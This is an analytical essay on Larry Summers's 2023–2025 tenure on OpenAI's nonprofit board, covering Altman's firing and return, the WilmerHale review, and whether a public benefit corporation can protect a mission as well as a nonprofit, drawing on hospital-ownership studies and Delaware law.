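# Larry Summers on OpenAI's mission, nonprofit governance and restructuring

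## What was OpenAI's board for, and how did Summers join it?

Larry Summers is an American economist who ran the US Treasury under President Clinton, served as president of Harvard, and later directed President Obama's National Economic Council. From November 2023 to November 2025 he sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The board is unusual because it belongs to a charity that controls the business. During Summers's two years, the board reviewed the previous directors' decision to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then changed the legal form of the business.

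### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, as OpenAI's *Our structure* still states it, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by campaigners against OpenAI's later plans, points out that the articles of incorporation contrast this purpose with "the private gain of any person".

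As a charity, OpenAI could not sell shares, and by 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid of its own design, a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

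Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In an email that the technology news site GeekWire found among court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". A cap that high matters only if the company makes an almost unheard-of amount of money. OpenAI had that case in mind, since it expected that, if it succeeded, it would make orders of magnitude more than it would owe its investors and staff.

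While the cap determined who got the money, OpenAI's board was in charge and had to serve the mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the principle in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. A nonprofit has no owners, he told the jury, and its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said that one of their most important jobs is to choose and judge the chief executive, and that they may properly dismiss one they conclude is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI had already said much the same on this point. When it proposed a new structure in December 2024, it complained that the existing one did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

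In practice, the board's control was incomplete. Microsoft's 2019 deal gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any change to the company's structure, and because Microsoft had supplied 85% of the investors' money, it could block such a change by itself. But Microsoft could not order the directors to do anything, and they had strong leverage over it. GeekWire notes that under the terms at the time, a declaration by the board that OpenAI had reached AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

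In October 2025 the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders and a public benefit written into its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit. The directors in November 2023 were instead supposed to put the mission first whenever it conflicted with investors' interests.

### Five days in November 2023

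On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Their public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no detail.

After stepping down, Toner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors did not want to slow OpenAI's work. McCauley testified in 2026 that the structure had attracted her because OpenAI had built it "to resist pressure from investors", but that it worked only if management kept the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She and Toner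 had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. According to one filing, Altman answered that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

So the board was doing the thing Schizer would later describe as its job. It took five days for the decision to collapse.

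Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit within hours. Microsoft, which had by then committed $13 billion, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening it had papers ready for a new subsidiary for him and anyone who followed him. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching the equity they stood to lose would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday the directors named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered Altman a job. On Monday 745 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, also signed it.

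Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new three-member board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it, and the other members would be Summers and D'Angelo, who was the only member of the old board to stay on.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, reads the surrender as a sign of the old directors' good faith, since they chose to leave rather than let the company empty out. That seems right, but the surrender also exposed a flaw in the board's design. The directors had full legal power over the chief executive and owed the investors nothing, but they depended on the investors' money and computers and on employees with a great deal of equity at stake, and both groups could leave. Nadella thought the directors did owe him something. He testified, according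 to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, that a board member should have called him beforehand, as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". A conventional company would probably have made that call, but the board's duty to the mission didn't require it.

### Who chose Summers?

Microsoft openly wanted changes. "Surprises are bad," Nadella said on the Monday of the crisis, as Jones reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (2023). The public learned only through Musk's lawsuit how closely Microsoft's executives then followed the choice of directors. A text thread from Tuesday, November 21, was released in January 2026 with many of the names blacked out, and most of those names came out at the trial in May.

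That morning Nadella asked Altman whether the plan was still a board of Summers, one other newcomer and "you three". Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other places were open. Nadella then discussed dozens of candidates with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Brad Smith, its president. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to Greene and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following March.

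By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but without a board seat. Smith thought the idea was too risky. He wrote that Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry." Altman replied that he would accept that, given his conversations with Summers and the state of things, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it too, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

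Summers and Taylor gave a different account in The Economist in 2024. Replying to criticism from Toner and McCauley, they wrote that the former board, including both critics, had asked them to serve.

Both accounts can be true. The nonprofit had no shareholders to elect directors, so the sitting directors had to appoint their successors, and Altman could not appoint anyone himself. Shear was talking to those directors while Altman was writing to Microsoft. The invitation therefore came from the old board, but only after a negotiation in which Altman, whom it had fired, took part and checked names with Microsoft, his largest backer. GeekWire's account of the thread doesn't make clear who first suggested Summers. But "accept" is an odd word to use of one's own favorite, so Summers was most likely part of a compromise that Altman could tolerate.

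Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it held no seat. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.) The board was surely legally free to ignore Nadella, but it was under pressure that Tuesday because nearly the whole staff was threatening to quit and Microsoft had a subsidiary ready to receive them. Still, Summers's appointment counts against the view that Microsoft picked the board, since Microsoft's president had argued against him.

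The texts do show that Altman had a say in who would judge him. The deal for his return included an inquiry into his firing. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, and Taylor and Summers oversaw it. Smith's warning shows that at least one of Altman's allies thought Summers might side against him.

### The first reactions

OpenAI nominated Summers for his deep ties to Wall Street and Washington, according to Metz (2025) in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. Those ties would have appealed to a company that needed enormous sums of money and expected governments to take an interest in it. Lopez, in *Economist Larry Summers joins the board of OpenAI*, pointed to his leadership in politics, on corporate boards and at Harvard.

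He was also an outsider with no job at OpenAI to protect, and Smith's alarm is decent evidence that nobody saw him as Altman's ally. Summers's independence from investors was less clear. Since 2011 he had been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, as Confino noted in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’* (2023). Confino judged the new board more favorable to Altman than the old one, although Altman had asked for a seat on it during the talks and did not get one.

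Governance specialists who spoke to Fortune (2023) found the new board underwhelming, partly because an all-white board had become all-male as well. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, told the jury in 2026 that she had been concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

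The angriest response came from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on public officials. In its statement, *Larry Summers’ Ascent to OpenAI Board is Awful News for Humanity* (2023), its director, Jeff Hauser, said there was "no greater indication that OpenAI is unserious about the interests of humanity". The group attacked Summers for promoting cryptocurrency and for his inflation forecasts, his many corporate ties and the trade policies of the Clinton years. It also asked whether he was the right person to protect workers from employers hoping to replace them with cheaper AI.

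Others criticized his record on financial regulation. The progressive news site Common Dreams cited his history of fighting tougher rules for risky financial instruments and quoted the economist Nomi Prins, who ranked him first among those responsible for the 2008 financial crisis. Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* recounts how Summers, while at the Treasury in the 1990s, led the push to deregulate derivatives and fought colleagues who disagreed. Derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, later played a central part in the crisis.

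Prins's ranking is a stretch, since so many people helped cause the disaster. But of all the complaints, this one is the most relevant to the job. OpenAI's directors might someday have to hold back a very profitable business for the public's sake, and Summers had argued against restraint in the best-known comparable decision of his career. His views on inflation are a much weaker guide to how he would supervise an AI company.

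Summers declined to tell Axios why he had joined the board, how long he meant to stay or what he hoped to achieve. His earlier remarks on AI were mostly about jobs. In April 2023, for example, he said ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class" and predicted that it would replace much of what doctors do before it replaced what nurses do.

Metz reported that Summers resigned on November 19, 2025, after two years on the board and after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. OpenAI had completed its conversion into a PBC 22 days earlier.

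## What did Summers say about the mission and the board's oversight?

Summers first discussed the job in public on December 1, 2023, on Bloomberg Television, where he was already a paid contributor. He called OpenAI's work "extraordinarily important" and said the company needed to be a "corporation with a conscience", according to Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023). He also wanted the company to be ready to cooperate with "key government officials" on regulation, national security and the development of the technology. On whether he had a plan for governing the company safely, he said, "I've been on the job two days", and his onboarding packet was due that weekend.

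Summers hadn't yet seen the paperwork, so it would be unfair to expect a plan from him. But "corporation with a conscience" is an odd description of OpenAI, because it could also describe an ordinary company that behaves well. OpenAI's directors had a stricter obligation, a legal duty to put the mission ahead of investors' profits. Summers may just have wanted a phrase that would work on television.

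### A day a week

In mid-October 2024, when Summers had been a director for almost a year, the podcaster Joseph Walker (2024) asked him in *Larry Summers* how much time OpenAI took up. Summers said about a day a week. He had spent part of that time learning about the technology from blogs, YouTube tutorials, economists' writings and conversations with OpenAI's staff. When Altman asked whether he wanted to learn to program the models, Summers said he was too old. He wanted to understand the technology the way a person can understand physics without learning the mathematics.

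Summers said OpenAI had gained revenue and market value "probably faster than any company in history" and had "all sorts of governance challenges and issues". He considered dealing with these part of his job, but didn't say what they were.

A day a week is a lot for an outside director, but some of what Summers knew about OpenAI's technology came from the people he was supposed to supervise. This dependence on management is hard to avoid in such a specialized business, but it is the same dependence McCauley described in court.

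Walker pointed out that if OpenAI built AGI, Summers would be one of nine people deciding whether it had done so. Summers explained how he was preparing but not how he would decide. He compared his position to being present when nuclear technology became possible, and said he would then want to talk to military strategists, doctors and people in the energy business as well as the physicists. He thought AI might matter more than any earlier technology because it could improve itself, whereas "fire doesn't make more fire". He expected AI to be doing between 25% and 75% of AI researchers' tasks within five years and declined to narrow the range.

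Summers came closest to discussing the mission when Walker asked about developing countries. He recalled how hard it had been for Americans in the early 19th century to learn how the British ran textile factories. With AI, he said, "what's known anywhere is likely to be known everywhere", and he thought this would probably do more than anything else to speed up development. He also expected AI to improve economic forecasts and policy. He rejected an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.6% over ten years, because it left out faster scientific progress and better decisions. But he found it hard to imagine growth ten times as fast as today's.

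Summers plainly believed AGI could do enormous good. It is much less clear what he thought the board should do if the public's benefit conflicted with the company's profits, and Walker didn't press him on it.

Walker asked for a "Larry Summers checklist" of conditions under which the government should nationalize AI. Summers doubted that it should. He said computers had transformed the military, yet nationalizing computing would never have been a good idea. He added that the government had put a man on the moon by controlling the project closely without taking it over. He called it "ahistoric" to treat nationalization as the main way for governments to take responsibility for a technology, though he was open to nationalizing some things. He also thought protecting American AI from spies was overwhelmingly important, but worried that some restrictions on information would slow American progress.

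Walker then asked how Bill Clinton would approach AGI if he were president. Summers said that both Clinton and Obama had preferred evolutionary solutions to revolutionary ones. He said governments should know what is going on and stay close to the main companies, but "establishing one particular structure" could do great harm if it pointed in the wrong direction. He was talking about government policy, not OpenAI's own structure, which the company was about to change. He defended a change in OpenAI's legal form in his next answer.

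In 2024 Summers gave governments much the same advice he had given OpenAI in 2023, that companies and officials should work closely together. The advice is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the companies' own boards in the meantime, because a government that is still learning and experimenting may not be ready to stop anyone. Five months before the Walker interview, two of Summers's predecessors on OpenAI's board had argued that the board wasn't up to the job.

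### The exchange in The Economist

In The Economist in late May 2024, Toner and McCauley defended the firing as part of the board's duty to "provide independent oversight" and protect the mission, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also argued that Altman's later return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance. They concluded that governments needed to regulate AI companies because the companies couldn't be relied on to govern themselves.

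Summers and Taylor replied on May 30, at the end of what Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) calls "the week of dueling op-eds". Summers signed the whole reply, though outsiders can't tell which sentences he wrote.

Summers and Taylor agreed that AI needed effective regulation and said OpenAI had been discussing the technology with government officials. Two days earlier, as it began training its next model, the company had announced a Safety and Security Committee led by board members.

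Summers and Taylor defended Altman. They wrote that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review of his firing, and that they had chaired the committee that oversaw it. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They said its findings "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. They added that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact, and regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues" that the review had examined thoroughly.

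Marcus agreed that the part about talks with governments was true but wasn't sure that Summers and Taylor had written the rest in good faith. That is hard to judge from outside, but OpenAI had published a summary of the review that March, which makes it easier to check whether they answered the complaint.

### What WilmerHale found

The committee hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, a week after Summers's television interview. According to OpenAI, the lawyers investigated problems raised with the old board and others they identified themselves. They concluded that the firing followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. They also found that the directors had not fired him over how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

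The old board fired Altman in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond to its concerns. The directors expected the firing to ease management problems inside the company and didn't foresee that it would destabilize the whole business. Even so, WilmerHale found that they had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

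Summers and Taylor's committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman regained his board seat, and three new directors joined: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created a board committee on mission and strategy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline may be the most useful of these changes, since it could give directors information that hadn't passed through the chief executive.

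### Did the reply answer Toner?

The finding that Summers and Taylor quoted mostly didn't answer Helen Toner's complaint that Altman had not been honest with the board. It concerns what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, not what Altman told the directors.

Another finding, which they left out of their discussion of safety, is more helpful to Toner. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public post of November 17, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted" the board's decision and its reasons. So the lawyers accepted that the directors had given their real reason for firing him. It is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether the lawyers thought the accusation was true.

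Summers and Taylor also stretched the finding about safety. WilmerHale concluded that worries about product safety had not led the old directors to fire Altman. That leaves open whether any safety problem *necessitated* replacing him, since directors can fire someone for one reason without considering another good one. Perhaps WilmerHale also looked for such a problem and found none, but the sentence that Summers and Taylor quoted doesn't establish that.

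A board almost never has to fire its chief executive, so WilmerHale's "did not mandate removal" finding is consistent with its other finding, that the old board was allowed to fire Altman. Directors have to decide whether they still trust the chief executive to run the organization, and if they don't, they can act long before the law or anyone else forces them to. A board with more confidence in Altman could also keep him, and the two findings don't establish which board had judged him correctly.

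When Summers and Taylor called Altman "highly forthcoming", they were describing how he treated them. He had just lost his job over an accusation that he wasn't candid with directors, and had got it back on terms that included an investigation overseen by these two men. Almost anyone would have been forthcoming in that position. Directors also have trouble noticing what a chief executive leaves out, and omissions were the old board's whole complaint. Six months of good behavior was still relevant to whether Altman should stay, since that decision was about the future, but it is weak evidence about what happened before November 2023.

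They responded similarly about ChatGPT, writing that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That helps explain why nobody thought the launch was a big event, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that the directors learned of the launch from social media.

In any case, Toner's point was about a pattern. She said on a podcast that week that Altman could explain away any single incident but not all of them together. The Wall Street Journal reported one incident of this kind, which would not have appeared on a list of safety problems or misstatements to investors. Several directors compared notes on their conversations with Altman and concluded that he had left one of them with the false impression that another thought Toner should leave the board.

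Still, Summers and Taylor have a reasonable case. If the lawyers had found clear proof that Altman told the board serious lies, they would probably have described his conduct more harshly. By May 2024 Toner and McCauley hadn't published such proof either. The old directors also hadn't asked Altman to respond to their concerns, which might have settled the matter. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, took a middle position. He thought the old directors meant well and had made a defensible mistake, but that they owed employees and others a convincing explanation once they fired Altman.

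Candor and safety are also harder to separate than Summers and Taylor suggested. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the 2026 trial that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, the paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, said that a board cannot accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice reported. He was assuming that Molo's account was true, which was not his role to decide. A director could object to such a falsehood without thinking the model itself was dangerous, but a board can't judge whether a model is safe if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about the testing.

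### A review without a report

The obvious way to settle these questions would be to read WilmerHale's report, but there isn't one.

In April 2026 The New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 16,000-word article "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?". The reporters discussed it with a law professor in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). The article's sources included memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They also reported, as Tech Brew noted, that the inquiry into the allegations against Altman had produced no written report.

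Farrow gave more detail that month in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. He said that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and that the public saw only OpenAI's press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with the hundreds of pages published from the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals. He said that many legal experts he had spoken to found the lack of a written report extraordinary, and that it shocked many people at OpenAI.

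Farrow also said that the directors who fired Altman had demanded the review as a condition of leaving. In The Economist, Summers and Taylor had presented it as the first thing they did after joining. Both accounts can be right, since the new directors did commission the review, but readers of the article might have assumed the decision was voluntary.

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such findings out of writing. Someone suing the company can obtain a written report, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect to see their words in print. Nobody has shown that the lawyers did a bad job. OpenAI said the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and the number of documents and interviews suggests the firm did real work.

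But nobody outside OpenAI can show that the review was a good one either. Summers and Taylor told Toner that it had dealt with her complaints, and they cited its size as a reason to believe them. But the fact that the lawyers reviewed 30,000 documents is reassuring only if someone can see what they concluded. The lack of a report was awkward inside OpenAI as well. To find out what WilmerHale had learned about the chief executive, a director who joined later would have had to ask someone who remembered the briefings.

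Before the review ended, the forum post *An OA update* predicted that it would clear Altman and suggested that its scope had probably been too narrow from the start. That was speculation, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the lawyers also pursued issues they found themselves. The post made a better point when it noted that Summers and Taylor were two of the three members of the interim board, so nobody could stop them from putting something in the report if they wanted it there. Their majority also meant they could have insisted on a written report and published at least part of it. Their decision not to is the weakest part of Summers's record on the review, because he later relied on the review's authority in public.

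Testimony at the May 2026 trial covered some of what a published report might have contained. Toner told the jury that the board's ignorance of ChatGPT's launch was part of a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception and poor management. He had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote to fire him, but soon regretted the firing and supported his return.

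Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and blamed the conflict on misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. The jury did not have to decide whether to believe him. KTVU reported that jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

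## Can a public benefit corporation protect a mission as well as a nonprofit, as Summers argued?

Near the end of the October 2024 interview, Walker asked how OpenAI's incentives would change if it became a PBC. Summers said that a PBC "can have all the incentives to responsible stewardship" that a nonprofit can, and that nonprofits, including hospitals, are sometimes "very much dominated by the commercial incentives" of the people inside them. He added that the law limits a nonprofit's ability to control a for-profit company, and that a public-interest mission needs a vehicle that can credibly raise capital. He didn't think the change would reflect any desire to move away from the public interest.

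The first two claims are only about what *can* happen. A PBC can behave well and a nonprofit can behave badly even if nonprofits are usually safer, so it matters how much the legal form changes the likelihood of each. Hospitals are a useful comparison because in the United States charities, for-profit companies and governments all run them, often in the same city and under the same health regulations.

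### Why trust a nonprofit?

A nonprofit can make a surplus but can't pay it out to owners. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann built the leading theory of nonprofits on this rule in 1980. People often buy things whose quality they can't check, such as nursing care for a confused parent. A for-profit provider can quietly cut corners and keep the savings. The head of a nonprofit gains less from doing so, which gives customers a reason to trust the nonprofit.

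The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a small model, which *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) describes alongside its rivals. The customer first agrees on a price. The person in charge then puts effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves the firm *k(e)* but lowers the quality that the customer can't see. Each further round of cuts saves less than the last.

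A for-profit owner keeps the savings as cash, and so keeps cutting costs until one more dollar's worth of effort saves only a dollar. The head of a nonprofit can enjoy a surplus only through perks, such as a nice office, which are worth some fraction *d* of the cash. If *d* is one half, the head stops cutting once a dollar's worth of effort saves less than two dollars. The nonprofit therefore cuts less, and hidden quality stays higher.

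Under the model, nonprofit status also gets harder to bear as a business's profits grow, because whoever chooses it gives up (1 − *d*) of them. With *d* at one half, that is $500,000 on a profit of $1 million and $5 billion on a profit of $10 billion. OpenAI's history fits this well, though by 2024 the company was far from Hansmann's pure nonprofit. Since 2019 its staff and investors had been able to take profits up to a cap, so the protection he described applied in full only to money above the cap. The change to a PBC removed the remaining protection.

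*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the theory. It concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy and that it is a mistake to compare only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. The objection seems fair, because a manager who gains little from cutting corners may still do it if nobody is likely to notice.

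Summers's point about insiders matches a theory that the economists Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch proposed in 1973, that a nonprofit hospital is really a cooperative run by its doctors. The doctors know more about medicine than anyone else in the hospital, so they can steer its spending. As Malani and his co-authors reconstruct the argument, an outside investor in a for-profit hospital has a claim on the profits, and so has a reason to learn enough to challenge the doctors. A nonprofit has no such investor, so the doctors are left in control.

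They then run the hospital to maximize income per doctor. Suppose ten doctors share $3 million a year after other costs, or $300,000 each. An eleventh would bring in another $250,000 and would work for $200,000. A profit-seeking owner would hire the eleventh doctor. But if the ten doctors running the nonprofit have to split its income equally, they would refuse, because each share would drop to about $295,000. Patients would lose a useful doctor because the insiders were protecting their own incomes.

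Malani and colleagues doubted this theory. It implies, for example, that a hospital might respond to higher demand by shrinking its medical staff and treating fewer patients, and they found little evidence of this. If forced to choose among the theories, they would pick the ones in which the people who run nonprofits care about more than money. They gave many caveats, including that few studies could distinguish between the theories.

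Still, the doctors' cooperative closely resembles OpenAI in 2023. The nonprofit's part-time directors depended on technical staff who understood the product far better than they did and who held a lot of equity. Summers had good reason to worry about insiders. But the problem Pauly and Redisch described doesn't clearly make a PBC the better choice. A PBC's shareholders have a reason to study the business and challenge the people running it, but mostly to protect their own returns. Protecting OpenAI's mission requires someone with an equally strong reason to ask whether a model is safe.

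### What hospitals do

The best evidence for Summers's argument is the economist Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), which studied a change in public funding that gave California's hospitals new financial reasons to treat poor patients. If nonprofits were more altruistic than for-profits, the two should have reacted differently. Duggan found that nonprofit decision-makers were "just as responsive to financial incentives" and no more altruistic. Government-owned hospitals did react differently, because local authorities cut their subsidies when the new money came in. Duggan also found no sign that the extra public spending had improved poor patients' health, which weakens the possible defense that nonprofits sought the money to spend it on the needy.

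In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (2005), Jill Horwitz, a law professor who studies nonprofits, examined which of more than 30 services urban hospitals offered from 1988 to 2000. She sorted the services by profitability, then estimated how likely hospitals with each type of ownership were to offer them, adjusting for size, teaching status, region and local demographics. Heart surgery was profitable, while psychiatric emergency care generally lost money because many of the patients were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Home health care was lucrative until Congress cut Medicare's payments for it in 1997.

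| Estimated chance that a hospital offers the service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery, average | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Psychiatric emergency care, average | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care, 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
| Home health care, 1996 | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Home health care, change from 1997 to 2000 | −37.5 points | −7.7 points | −1.5 points |

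The most striking figures are for home health care, which for-profit hospitals quickly began offering when it was profitable and dropped just as quickly when it no longer was. Nonprofits moved in the same direction, but their withdrawal was only about a fifth as large. This is hard to reconcile with Duggan's finding that the two respond alike, though Duggan studied one state and a different kind of payment.

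Horwitz's numbers have weaknesses. Almost 20% of hospitals didn't answer the survey behind them, and for-profits were especially likely not to. The gap between nonprofits and for-profits in psychiatric emergency care passes only one of Horwitz's two statistical tests. Hospitals of different types may also differ in ways that nobody measured. But Horwitz and the economist Austin Nichols found a similar pattern in a 2022 analysis of about 2,500 urban hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported a gap of 6.2 percentage points between nonprofits and similar for-profits in how likely they were to offer services that tend to lose money, and a gap of 9 points between government hospitals and for-profits. Patients don't necessarily need the services that lose money, and Medical Economics noted that Horwitz and Nichols couldn't conclude that any one type of hospital offered a better mix of services.

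Summers was right that nonprofit hospitals chase money, but on most of this evidence they chase it less than for-profit hospitals do. His example is therefore weaker support for the idea that legal form doesn't matter.

Summers could have emphasized competition more. In the 2022 analysis, nonprofits behaved more like for-profits where for-profits had a larger share of the market. Horwitz and Nichols (2011), in *Rural Hospital Ownership*, found the same pattern in rural areas, where nonprofits with more for-profit competitors offered more profitable services and fewer unprofitable ones. Other researchers found that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets inflated their bills at similar rates to their for-profit rivals. OpenAI competes with some of the richest companies in the world, so the hospital evidence suggests that its nonprofit parent would have struggled to keep it from acting like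 them. But a PBC faces the same rivals and has a weaker legal duty to resist acting like them.

The hospital studies also can't settle the question, because they compare charities with for-profits in general and don't single out PBCs. The law is the best place to look for an answer about PBCs.

### To balance or to put first

Under OpenAI's old structure, the capped-profit company's operating agreement said that the company's duty to the mission and Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The directors of a Delaware PBC, by contrast, have a duty only to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

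Suppose holding back a model for six months would cost OpenAI $5 billion and make a serious accident somewhat less likely. Directors who had to put the mission first would have to wait if they judged that the mission required it. The directors of a PBC may wait, or they may release the model if they have weighed the danger. Delaware law protects either decision if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest, and choose something a sensible person could have approved.

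This freedom gives PBC directors who want to put safety ahead of profit a stronger legal position than they would have at an ordinary company, which is the best argument for Summers's first claim. But he was comparing a PBC with a nonprofit, whose directors can't trade the mission for money.

Not For Private Gain emphasized this difference in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May 2025, just after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. The campaigners welcomed the news as possibly "a step in the right direction", but explained why control might not be enough. A shareholder with most of the votes can elect directors and approve or reject the largest transactions, but it doesn't run the company. And directors elected by the nonprofit would owe exactly the same duty to balance as directors elected by investors.

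The letter's sharpest argument, made in a footnote, is that the power to fire directors might not protect the mission. If the PBC's directors decided that their duty required them to favor profit in a particular case, the nonprofit could fire them (if it had that power, which was still unclear in May). But their replacements would face the same facts under the same duty, and might feel bound to make the same choice even if they expected to be fired for it. This probably overstates the problem, because the duty to balance gives directors so much discretion that the nonprofit could usually find people willing to use it for the mission. Still, the nonprofit would then be relying only on its choice of directors, whereas before it could also rely on a rule.

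The campaigners thought the rule could be saved, and asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write into the PBC's charter that its directors owed their first duty to the mission, ahead of shareholders' interests. They pointed out that Delaware allows a company to put such terms in its charter. One of the signatories was Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs. So even Summers's critics agreed that a PBC can have a nonprofit's commitments, but these have to be written in because the standard form doesn't include them. The charter that OpenAI adopted that October went partway, putting the mission first on questions of safety and security.

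### Who can sue?

A duty protects a mission better if someone can enforce it. State attorneys general can sue a charity's directors for departing from its purpose. Because OpenAI's nonprofit fully controlled the capped-profit company, this authority extended to the business too.

They have no such direct power over a PBC's directors who put profit ahead of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the two, and Delaware's statute requires those suing to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. For OpenAI, that is about $17 billion in stock at a valuation of $852 billion. A user whom the company has harmed can't sue on these grounds, and neither can an employee acting alone with a few million dollars in stock.

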